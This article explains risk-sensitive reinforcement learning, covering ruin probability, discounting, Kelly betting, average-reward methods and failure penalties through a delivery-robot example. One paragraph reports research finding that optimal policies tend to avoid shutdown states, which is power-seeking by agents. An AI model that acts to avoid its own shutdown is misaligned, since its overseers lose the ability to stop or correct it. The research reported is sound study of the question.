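# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the avoidance of irreversible failure

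## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximize, and what is an absorbing failure state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play backgammon and Go and controllers for acrobatic helicopter flight. The usual goal is to maximize the total reward, averaged over many runs. This average can be high even when some runs end in an irreversible loss, such as a wrecked robot or an empty betting account. Under some conditions, the behavior with the highest average keeps taking small risks of such a loss until one occurs. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning studies objectives that consider the spread of outcomes, or the chance of disaster,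 as well as the average.

### States, rewards and the return

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon, which is the number of decisions the agent makes. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A learning agent doesn't know P or R at first and must learn about both from experience, though a human designer chooses what to reward.

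*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for each time step on the road. The direct route takes 10 time steps and earns 90 points, but it runs through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone will destroy the robot. The safe route avoids the crowd, takes 20 time steps and earns 80 points. We can write this as an MDP in which each trip is one step and the robot is either working or destroyed. A working robot picks a route. If someone destroys it, it earns 0 on that trip and every later one.

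A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be fixed ("always take the direct route"), it can involve a coin flip, and it can change over time. Each run under a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return of the run is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a finite horizon, the discount factor γ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum. Baumann and colleagues start from this objective. Over an infinite horizon, a plain sum can grow without limit, and all policies that keep collecting reward then have the same infinite return. A γ below 1 avoids this problem. One point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.99. The discount factor therefore also determines how far ahead the agent plans. For the delivery robot, γ applies once per trip, not once per time step on the road.

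The value of a state s under a policy π, Vπ(s), is the expected return of a run that starts in s and follows π. "Expected" means averaged over all the runs that could happen, each weighted by its probability. Values in neighboring states depend on one another through the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · Vπ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent expects now plus the discounted average value of wherever it lands next. For the best achievable value V(s), the agent takes the maximum over actions at every step:

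V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

When γ is below 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation as an update converges to the solution, and many learning algorithms approximate this procedure. Buffet and colleagues also note that a standard MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state. An agent that ranks policies only by their average return is risk-neutral.

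Let D be the value to the robot of always going direct, and S the value of always going the safe way. Then D = 0.99 · (90 + γD) + 0.01 · 0, and S = 80 + γS. Which is larger depends on γ.

### Failure, hazard and ruin

An absorbing state, such as "destroyed", is one the agent can never leave, whatever it does. Absorbing states need not be bad, since a won game of chess is also final. A failure state is an absorbing state that represents catastrophe and yields no further reward, and ruin is entry into it. By the Bellman equation, the value of a failure state is exactly 0, so ruin affects expected return only by removing the rewards the agent would otherwise have received. If those rewards are mostly negative, such as minus one point for every step until the job is finished, an agent that fails early gets a higher return than one that keeps struggling.

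The same formalism covers the end of a training episode, which can mislead because an agent in training is usually restarted after it reaches a terminal state. A simulated robot can be destroyed thousands of times and learn from each failure, but a robot destroyed on the street can't be restarted.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, measure the danger of a policy by its lifetime ruin probability, the probability that a run ever enters what they call an error state. Their main example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include an explosion in the yield figure when lives are at stake. They track ruin with a separate signal that equals 1 on the step when a run enters an error state and 0 on every other step.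 The signal sums to 1 over a run that fails and 0 over a run that doesn't, so the expected sum is the probability of ruin. Lifetime ruin probability is therefore also a value function, with this signal as its reward and γ = 1.

They also tested whether the variance of the return could serve the same purpose, and found that it could not. In their grid-world experiments, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible, so low variance does not show that a policy avoids failure.

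Measuring the probability of failure requires leaving out the discount. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a discounted version, in which a failure at step t counts as γ^t. This quantity is zero exactly when the agent never fails, which is enough for the paper's purposes. But it is a poor measure of how likely failure is, because at γ = 0.99, certain failure at step 1,000 counts as about 0.00004.

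The hazard is the probability of ruin in a single step, given survival so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the agent survives T steps with probability (1 − h)^T, and the probability of ruin by step T is

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Steps | Ruin so far, hazard 1% | Ruin so far, hazard 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

At a hazard of 1% per trip, the robot has a 50% chance of being lost by trip 69 and lasts 100 trips on average. Cutting the hazard to a tenth makes it last roughly ten times as long. But for any constant hazard h above zero, the probability of surviving T trips, (1 − h)^T, approaches zero as T grows, so the lifetime ruin probability is still 1.

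If the hazard changes over time, ruin is not always certain. The chance of surviving forever is the product of all the factors (1 − hₜ), where hₜ is the hazard on trip t. Provided no single hazard equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Suppose the robot takes the direct route on trip t with probability 1/t² and the safe route otherwise. Its hazard on trip t is 0.01/t², the hazards sum to about 0.016, and the lifetime ruin probability is about 1.6%. Now suppose it takes the direct route with probability 1/t. Those hazards also shrink toward zero, but their sum is infinite, so ruin is certain. Even so, the chance of destruction within the first million trips is only about 13%, and an observer could not tell from the robot's record over those trips that its policy will eventually destroy it.

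*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that a known constant hazard has the same effect on expected values as an exponential discount, where γ is the probability that the run continues for another step. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) makes the conversion explicit by replacing the discount with a terminal state added to the MDP. So a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if each step carried a 1% chance of ending the run.

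The imaginary hazard is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a safe action to a dangerous one. It also makes future rewards count for less, which reduces how much the agent stands to lose by dying. For the direct route, the probabilities of surviving the real and imaginary hazards multiply, so each further trip counts 0.99γ times as much as the one before.

If the agent is unsure how large the hazard is, the survival curve changes shape. Fedus and colleagues, following Sozou, show that when beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01, this probability is 50% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. If the hazard were known to be 1%, it would be 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. Survival falls more slowly under uncertainty because the hazard may be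 much lower than average, but it still approaches zero.

### Viable states

The delivery robot can reduce its hazard to zero by taking the safe route. Many agents have no zero-hazard option, and changing their objective cannot create one.

A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. An agent can be in an unviable state before it fails. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to brake has not crashed yet, but it will crash however the driver steers. Massiani and colleagues define the viability kernel as the set of all viable states. They study deterministic systems, in which a trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within finite time.

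When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may be able to reduce its risk of failure without eliminating it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) separates problems where the agent can avoid dead ends entirely from problems where it may hit one "no matter how hard the agent tries." Its example of the second kind is climbing Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, but a party that reaches its goal is out of danger, so the probability of survival lies between 0 and 1 and a good plan raises it. The paper notes that if death is assigned an infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost, so minimizing expected cost can't distinguish a careful plan from a reckless one. For such problems, it proposes maximizing the probability of reaching the goal and using cost only to break ties.

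When the agent cannot reach any viable state, ruin is certain under every policy. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, this is because the agent has at least some fixed probability ε > 0 of failing within a fixed number of steps, from every state it can reach and whatever it does. After m such stretches, its probability of survival is at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows.

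Similar results show that a system with a continuous range of states has a chance of surviving forever only if it has a region where the hazard is zero. According to a theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point if and only if the safe region contains no absorbing set, a part of the region that the system never leaves once inside. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a version for systems with no choice of action and with disturbances of limited size. If such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from even one state, then some set of states is safe against every possible sequence of disturbances.

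An agent may have no viable state if there is no limit on the size of disturbances. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give Gaussian noise as the standard case in which the chance of staying safe forever is zero. Gaussian shocks can be any size, so one eventually pushes the system out of any bounded safe region. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) simulates two-legged walkers on ground whose slope changes at random with each step, following a Gaussian distribution. The walkers keep going indefinitely on flat ground, but with any roughness the probability of a fall tends to 1 over time. The study therefore compares designs by the average number of steps before the first fall. Whether an agent has any viable state can therefore depend on how its designers model extreme events, about which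 they usually have the least data.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compute the lowest achievable ruin probability over a finite horizon by working backward, much as with the Bellman equation. At the final step the ruin probability is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and at each earlier step the agent picks the action with the lowest average ruin probability over the next states. In finite MDPs, this result approaches the lowest lifetime ruin probability as the horizon grows, but it may not when there are infinitely many states. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an agent picks any whole number, jumps to it, and then has to count down by one per step, failing when it reaches 1. The agent can outlast any finite horizon by picking a large enough number, so the lowest ruin probability is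 0 at every finite horizon, but the lowest lifetime ruin probability is 1 because the countdown always ends.

### A bet on any fraction of wealth

The robot risks ruin in a sudden accident, but a gambler can also be ruined by gradual losses. In the 60% bet, an agent repeatedly stakes a fraction f of its wealth W, where f is between 0 and 1. It gains an amount equal to the stake with probability 0.6, so W becomes (1 + f)W, and loses the stake with probability 0.4, so W becomes (1 − f)W. Baumann and colleagues analyze a similar bet on a fair coin, which pays 50% of the stake on heads and takes 40% of it on tails. They explain that the reward in such a game depends on everything the agent has won and lost before, which violates the Markov assumption unless wealth is the state.

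Ruin here means zero wealth, and it is absorbing because an agent with nothing has nothing to stake. Every positive level of wealth is viable, since the agent can stake nothing. The hazard is 40% per round at f = 1 and strictly zero at any lower f, because a loss then always leaves something behind. But the agent can still lose nearly everything. If it stakes half its wealth each round and loses ten times in a row, it has less than a thousandth of its original wealth left.

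Researchers have proposed several changes to the objective that might protect agents like these. A failure penalty keeps expected return as the objective but subtracts a fixed number of points when the agent enters the failure state. Exponential utility applies an exponential function to each return before averaging, so that bad runs weigh more than good ones. Conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst runs, for instance the worst 5%. A constrained MDP maximizes expected return but caps an expected cost, which can be the probability of ruin. Growth-rate objectives rank policies by how fast wealth grows over one long run, rather than by the average return over many runs.

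## When does maximizing expected return lead to almost certain ruin?

An agent that maximizes expected return accounts for ruin through the later rewards it would lose. Baumann and colleagues note that the delivery robot's direct route has a higher average reward per trip, about 89 points against 80 for the safe route. But that comparison covers only a single trip. An agent that ranks policies by expected return over many trips may well choose the safe route if ruin would lose it enough future reward.

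### The value of continuing

Let V be the value of a working robot that is about to start a trip. If it takes the direct route now, its expected return is 0.99 · (90 + γV), or 89.1 + 0.99γV. If it takes the safe route, its expected return is 80 + γV. The direct route is better when

9.1 > 0.01 · γV

The left side is the expected extra reward from taking the direct route on this trip, allowing for the 1% of trips that earn nothing. The right side is the expected loss of future reward, which is the hazard multiplied by the discounted value of continuing, γV. In general, a risk-neutral agent accepts a hazard h for an immediate expected gain g when g > hγV.

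A robot that always takes the safe route has V = 80/(1 − γ). Putting this into the inequality gives a threshold of γ = 9.1/9.9, or about 0.919. Below the threshold, the robot prefers the direct route. It faces the same choice before every trip, so it takes the direct route every time until it is destroyed, which eventually happens with probability 1. At γ = 0.9, always taking the direct route is worth 817 points and always taking the safe route is worth 800. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 4,477 points and the safe route is worth 8,000.

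*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that, for most reward functions, the policies that maximize long-run average reward avoid terminal states, because an agent in a terminal state can't go on to any other. In an example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state. For most ways of assigning rewards, shutdown is the least likely to be optimal, whatever the discount factor. But an agent that refuses certain shutdown may still accept a small chance of it. At γ = 0.9, the robot would want more than 817 points to accept certain destruction, yet it accepts a 1% chance of destruction on every trip for an extra 9.1 points.

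### Short horizons

The table shows how the robot's choice depends on the discount factor. The last column gives the highest hazard per trip at which the robot still chooses the direct route, assuming, as before, that a completed trip on that route earns 90 points.

| Discount factor | Always direct (1% hazard) | Always safe | Highest hazard accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 817 | 800 | 1.23% |
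| 0.95 | 1,497 | 1,600 | 0.62% |
| 0.99 | 4,477 | 8,000 | 0.125% |
| 0.999 | 8,107 | 80,000 | 0.0125% |

The robot accepts less risk when γ is higher, but for any γ below 1, it will still take the direct route on every trip if the hazard is small enough. At γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.1%, the direct route is worth 8,181 points and the safe one 8,000, so the robot goes direct every time until it is destroyed. A smaller hazard delays its destruction, but also leads agents with a higher γ to take the direct route.

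Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a threshold like the robot's, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, any policy that maximizes discounted return also maximizes the long-run average reward. They also derive an upper bound on the threshold from the MDP's rewards and transition probabilities, but a designer who doesn't know the hazard can't use this bound. The threshold is also sensitive to the hazard. For the robot, it rises from 0.919 to 0.992 when the hazard falls from 1% to 0.1%.

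Designers may also choose γ for reasons unrelated to the task. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that in some applications γ is an artificial parameter that helps the learning algorithm converge or makes its estimates less noisy. The chosen value still determines how much hazard the agent will accept.

Discounting causes the same problem in insurance mathematics. *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty* (Strini and Thonhauser, 2021) describes a company that decides how much of its surplus to pay out as dividends. The surplus grows on average but fluctuates at random, and the company fails when the surplus reaches zero. In the standard models, the company maximizes expected discounted dividends by paying out all surplus above a fixed level. The surplus can then never grow beyond that level, so a long enough run of losses eventually ruins the company with probability 1.

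If the company paid no dividends, its probability of ever being ruined would be e^(−2μx/σ²), where x is its starting surplus, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the surplus's growth per unit of time. With x = σ²/μ, that is about 13.5%. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) studies a model in which claims of random size arrive at random times. If the discount rate is high enough, the best level of surplus to keep is zero, so the company pays out all its capital at once, then pays out premiums as they arrive, and the first claim ruins it.

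An agent that doesn't discount can still have a short horizon if it plans for a fixed number of trips. Suppose the robot maximizes the undiscounted sum of its rewards (γ = 1) over 1,000 trips. The direct route is then better on a given trip if the trips after it are worth less than 910 points. The last 10 trips are worth 852 points and the last 11 are worth 933, so the robot takes the safe route 989 times and the direct route for the last 11 trips. This raises its expected total from 80,000 points to about 80,053, but gives it a 10.5% chance of destruction.

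This plan makes sense if the robot is worthless after its last trip. But if its owner keeps renewing the contract and the robot plans only to the end of the current one, it runs the same 10.5% risk at the end of each one. It is then more likely than not to be lost within seven contracts, and certain to be lost eventually.

### Stakes that grow with success

Planning further ahead favors caution for the delivery robot, but not in the 60% bet. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth W has an expected wealth of (1 + 0.2f)W after one round. This is highest at f = 1, where expected wealth grows by 20% per round. After 20 all-in bets, expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the starting wealth. But the agent has money left only if it wins all 20 bets, which has probability 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. The entire average comes from this one outcome, in which the agent holds about a million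 times its starting wealth.

As the number of all-in bets grows, the expected payoff rises and the chance of avoiding ruin falls. After 100 bets, the expected payoff is about 83 million times the starting wealth, but the chance of having anything left is less than 1 in 10²².

The value of continuing is proportional to this agent's wealth, so it doesn't deter the agent from staking everything. Suppose each dollar the agent carries into the next round has an expected value of k dollars by the end of the game. An agent with wealth W can then expect kW if it stakes nothing this round and 0.6 · k · 2W = 1.2kW if it stakes everything. A longer game increases k, but k multiplies both amounts, so staking everything still has the higher expected value. For the robot, in contrast, a longer horizon increases what it loses if it is destroyed but not what it gains from a faster trip, because earning 90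 points today doesn't increase what it earns per trip tomorrow.

Changing the discount factor γ doesn't help either. If the reward in each round is the change in wealth, staking everything has the highest expected return at every γ below about 0.833, and its expected return is infinite at or above that value. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* that staking everything also maximizes expected return in their fair-coin version of the bet.

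*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) showed that a gambler with an advantage maximizes expected capital by betting all of it every time, and that a gambler who continues to do so goes broke with probability 1. Kelly also considered a gambler who may bet one dollar each week but can't reinvest the winnings. He concluded that this gambler should maximize his expected gain on each bet, and would eventually get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently. If he had a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, he would be $20 ahead on average after 100 weeks, with only about a 2% chance of being behind. The odds are the same in both games, so the ruin comes from reinvesting everything.

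Kelly acknowledged that for a game with a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. An agent that values a million dollars a million times as much as one dollar makes no mistake by staking everything. But designers may make expected return the objective without meaning to accept likely ruin in exchange for a small chance of a fortune.

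When winnings are capped, maximizing expected return can favor cautious bets, because a rare enormous win can no longer make up for all the runs that end in ruin. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Eighteen participants bet everything on a single flip, and 28% of all participants finished with less than $2. But payouts were capped at $250, which made going all in a poor way to maximize the expected payout. A player who does so on the first three flips has only a 21.6% chance of still having money, so the expected payout is at most $54. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who bet a constant 10% to 20% of their money had a 95% chance of reaching the cap, which makes the expected payout just under $240.

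### Averages over an unlimited run

Average-reward reinforcement learning drops the discount factor altogether. It ranks policies by their gain, the expected reward per step over an unlimited run:

g = lim (1/N) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N], as N → ∞

This solves the robot's problem. If the robot always goes direct, its expected lifetime total is 8,910 points, so its average per trip falls to zero as the number of trips grows. The safe route has a gain of 80. The direct route's average falls to zero at any constant hazard above zero, so the designer doesn't need to set a threshold.

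However, much of the theory of average-reward learning excludes problems like the robot's. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) makes the common unichain assumption, which is that under each policy the agent ends up moving around within a single set of states, whichever state it starts in. If an MDP with finitely many states has an absorbing failure state, that state must be the whole set, so every policy ends in failure. All policies then have a gain of zero, and a careful policy scores the same as a reckless one.

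*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) mentions that simply adding a small probability of returning to the starting state from every state makes the assumption hold. A destroyed robot then sometimes returns to the start. If it returns with probability 10% per trip, the direct route earns 81.7 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, so the robot takes the direct route. These figures are exactly a tenth of the discounted values at γ = 0.9. Restarting with probability 1 − γ ranks the routes the same way as discounting by γ, so this fix brings back the short horizon that average reward was supposed to remove.

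*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) presents algorithms for the general case, in which some mistakes are permanent. The method divides the states into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was. It learns the best average reward available inside each region, then decides whether the agent should stay or leave. For the robot, "working" is a region in which only the safe route is allowed, and taking the direct route counts as a possible exit. Staying is worth 80 points per trip and leaving is worth less, so the robot stays. The algorithms don't require the transition probabilities or rewards in advance, but they do require the set of states each action can lead to. In this example, someone has to tell the robot that the direct route can end in destruction.

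Even when the agent finds the policy with the highest gain, that policy can accept large risks if it takes them a limited number of times. Suppose the robot can move to a richer district, where safe trips earn 100 points instead of 80, but has a 10% chance of being destroyed on the way. Its gain from moving is 0.9 · 100 = 90, compared with 80 for staying, so it moves. Now suppose there are 20 such moves in a row, each with the same risk and each raising earnings per trip by 25%. Every move multiplies the gain by 0.9 · 1.25 = 1.125, so the robot makes all of them. Its gain rises from 80 to about 844 points per trip, but its chance of surviving all 20 moves is only 12%. With 50 moves, that chance is about 0.5%.

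Here, the robot ends up destroyed because it gives so much weight to future earnings. If a move takes as long as one trip and earns nothing, a robot with γ below about 0.889 never starts the journey, because it too heavily discounts the higher earnings that would follow. A long horizon discourages an agent from accepting a hazard that recurs forever for a fixed benefit, but makes it more willing to risk everything for a lasting improvement.

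In the 60% bet, wealth can grow without limit, so the gain can't rank one positive stake above another. For any constant stake f above zero, expected wealth grows exponentially, and the expected gain in wealth per round goes to infinity. Over any finite number of rounds, the expected average is highest for the agent that stakes everything. Yet in a single run of all-in bets, the agent soon loses all its money, and its average change in wealth per round goes to zero. Baumann and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the order of operations, since average-reward learning still takes an expectation across runs before taking the long-term limit. The standard theory avoids the problem by restricting rewards to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, which rules out wealth that compounds without limit.

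### Caution and gambling near failure

The robot has so far faced the same hazard on every trip, but in many problems the danger depends on how close the agent is to failure. A risk-neutral agent may then be careful in some states and reckless in others. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies this in a simple model. The state S is a whole number that measures the agent's distance from failure, which happens when S is 0 or below. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount. A risky action raises S by one amount with probability p and lowers it by another with probability 1 − p. The reward is the change in S. Chen writes the discount factor γ as β, but this β is unrelated to the one that measures risk aversion in exponential utility.

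Chen solved the Bellman equation numerically for 495 combinations of payoffs, probabilities and discount factors. In growth environments, both the safe and the risky action raise S on average, and the risky one raises it more, while in decline environments both lower it, and the risky one lowers it more. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore always take the risky action in growth environments and never take it in decline environments. Near failure, however, the optimal policy takes the safe action in growth environments and the risky action in decline environments.

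In Chen's main growth example, the safe action adds 1 point. The risky action adds 24 points with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95. The policy that maximizes expected return takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest failure and the risky action everywhere else. The agent gambles most of the time, but its lifetime probability of ruin is zero because it risks losing 30 points only when it has more than 30.

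This result depends partly on the value of −100 that Chen's agent receives when it fails, in addition to losing its future rewards. From one step above failure, taking small safe steps up to 31 is worth about 29 points, while gambling first is worth about 3. If failure were worth 0, as in the robot example, gambling would be worth about 36 and the agent would gamble. The agent needs 30 safe steps to leave the danger zone, and by then discounting has reduced the value of everything beyond it to 21%. Without the penalty, the loss of future rewards would be enough to keep the agent careful only toward the outer edge of the 30 states, not when it is very close to failure and far from anything valuable.

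Chen also compares the model with prospect theory, an account of human choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. Chen measures a similar ratio: the drop in the agent's value when it loses the risky bet, divided by the rise when it wins. Far from failure, this ratio settles at

(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z)

where r is the size of the loss relative to the win, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1. The ratio is about 2.23 in the main growth example. Even when the loss and the win are the same size, it is 2.14 at p = 0.65 and β = 0.95, although the agent's rewards are linear and it has no built-in dislike of losses. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behavior. Nor does a ratio above 1 mean that the agent is cautious, since in these growth environments it always gambles when it is far enough from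 failure.

In the decline environments, both actions move the agent toward failure on average, and Chen concludes that it fails with probability 1 whatever it does. In the main example, the safe action subtracts 16 points. The risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 states nearest failure, where the safe action would make it fail immediately and the risky action has a 40% chance of moving it away from failure. Chen calls this the "hail Mary effect", after a desperate last pass in American football. The agent gambled in the states nearest failure in all 69 decline configurations.

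The agent can't survive under any objective, and gambling gives it a chance to live longer, so this behavior isn't a defect in the objective. The stakes are high because Chen assigns failure a value of −100,000 in this example. Discounting makes that loss smaller the later it comes, so the agent accepts slightly larger expected losses to delay it. If failure were worth 0, the agent would take the safe step, lose 16 points and fail at once, since staying alive would only bring further losses.

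The same would be true of the delivery robot if its safer route carried a hazard of 0.1% instead of none. A risk-neutral robot with a long horizon would still choose that route, because it would last ten times as long on average. In such cases, the objective affects how long the agent lasts and how much reward it collects before it fails.

Chen tested whether an agent could learn these policies from experience by training one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The agent didn't know the transition probabilities and trained for 500,000 episodes, starting each one in a random state and choosing a random action half the time. Its learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact solution in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example, and it learned both the cautious zone and the gambling zone. The training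 conditions were favorable because random starts and actions gave the agent plenty of experience of failure, whereas an agent in the real world may never experience a rare failure before it needs to avoid one. Both zones remained when Chen added random noise to the size of each move, up to half the size of a risky loss. The model has only one dimension, two actions and one failure boundary, and Chen leaves larger problems and deep reinforcement learning to future work.

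## Can a large enough penalty for failure solve the problem?

So far, a destroyed delivery robot has lost only the deliveries it would have made later. A real owner would also pay for a new robot, and perhaps for injuries in the crowd. The simplest remedy is to include these costs in the reward as a failure penalty of C points.

### Putting a price on failure

The argument for a large penalty is that the agent accepts ruin because its rewards are wrong, not because it averages them. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing an expected sum of rewards can express everything we mean by goals, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to axioms under which a discounted sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences. If so, a designer who wants a more careful agent only has to find the right value for C.

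*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check that number by comparing a crash, a successful trip and staying parked. According to the continuity axiom of utility theory, there is some probability of crashing at which a rational agent is indifferent between setting out and staying parked. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip is worth 90 points, and the robot's owner is indifferent when the trip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. Then the penalty C must satisfy 0.9999 · 90 = 0.0001 · C, so C is about 900,000. With this penalty, the robot accepts the same risks on that trip as its owner would, and its designers can keep the Bellman equation and the standard learning algorithms.

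Every real trip carries some risk of a death, so a designer who rejects the axiom and holds that no number of deliveries justifies any such risk could never send the robot out.

In practice, designers have often set the penalty far too low. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The other two gave a higher return for staying parked than for a certain crash. But Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that even the stricter of these would give a higher return for driving than for staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Agents trained on these rewards could be reckless even if maximizing expected return were a sound objective.

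For the delivery robot, a modest penalty is enough. The penalty adds to the future reward γV that the robot stands to lose, so the safe route is now better when

C > 910 − γV

If the robot takes the safe route from then on, V = 80/(1 − γ), which gives

C > (910 − 990γ)/(1 − γ)

The penalty must exceed 190 points at γ = 0.9 and 830 points at γ = 0.5. Above γ = 0.919 the threshold is negative, because the robot prefers the safe route even without a penalty. For a general hazard h, the penalty C must exceed 10/h − 90 − γV, so the required penalty rises steeply as the hazard falls.

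| Hazard of the direct route | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 830 | 190 | none needed |
| 0.1% | 9,830 | 9,190 | 1,990 |
| 0.01% | 99,830 | 99,190 | 91,990 |

### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty works for a broad class of problems. They assume deterministic dynamics and an upper limit T on how long an agent can survive after leaving the viability kernel.

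From any state outside the kernel, the agent fails within T steps whatever it does. It can collect only a limited amount of reward before then, and the discounted penalty for failing is at least γ^T · C. Raising C can therefore make the value of every such state arbitrarily low. Inside the kernel, the agent can always avoid failure, so the value of these states has a lower bound that doesn't depend on C. Once C is large enough, the value of every state outside is so far below that of every state inside that leaving the kernel is never optimal. Massiani and colleagues call the result a safe value function. Every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from every viable state and earns the highest return possible without failing.

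A penalty above the threshold does no harm in this theory. It lowers the value only of states that the agent already avoids, so a designer who doesn't know the threshold can overshoot it.

The required penalty can be very large if failure is slow. In one example from the paper, a robot on a shelf loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains a point per unit of time while falling off the near end. If rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time and driving the length of the shelf takes 5 units, the required penalty is about 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 unit, 295 for a fall of 5 units and 44,000 for a fall of 10 units. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which in this case is going over the edge rather than hitting the ground.

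The threshold also depends on the other rewards. For a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6, any penalty above zero was enough when the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit. When the designers instead gave 1 point for each step near the right height, regardless of speed, the satellite could earn points on its way to a crash, and they needed a penalty of 111.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a bound that is easier to calculate. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a limit H on the time between the point of no return and the failure itself. Their agent pays C at every step after failure, which is equivalent to a single payment of C/(1 − γ). An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on. A safe action can be followed by at least the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action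 is therefore better when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the one-time penalty must exceed about 11 points if H is 10, 173 if H is 100 and 15,000 if H is 500. Massiani and colleagues' formula requires the value of the worst viable state, which a designer rarely knows, but this one requires only the range of rewards, the discount factor and H. The paper's algorithm estimates that range from the rewards observed so far and updates C as it learns.

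### When failure is a matter of chance

Both proofs assume that an unsafe action makes failure certain. The delivery robot's direct route leads to failure only 1% of the time, so a penalty of C lowers the route's value by 0.01C. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances are, but they don't prove it.

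When an MDP has finitely many states and actions, a finite penalty works from any viable state. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the nonzero discounted probabilities of failure among them have a smallest value. A large enough penalty therefore makes every policy that can fail worse than the best policy that never fails. To choose that penalty, the designer needs to know how small the smallest nonzero probability is.

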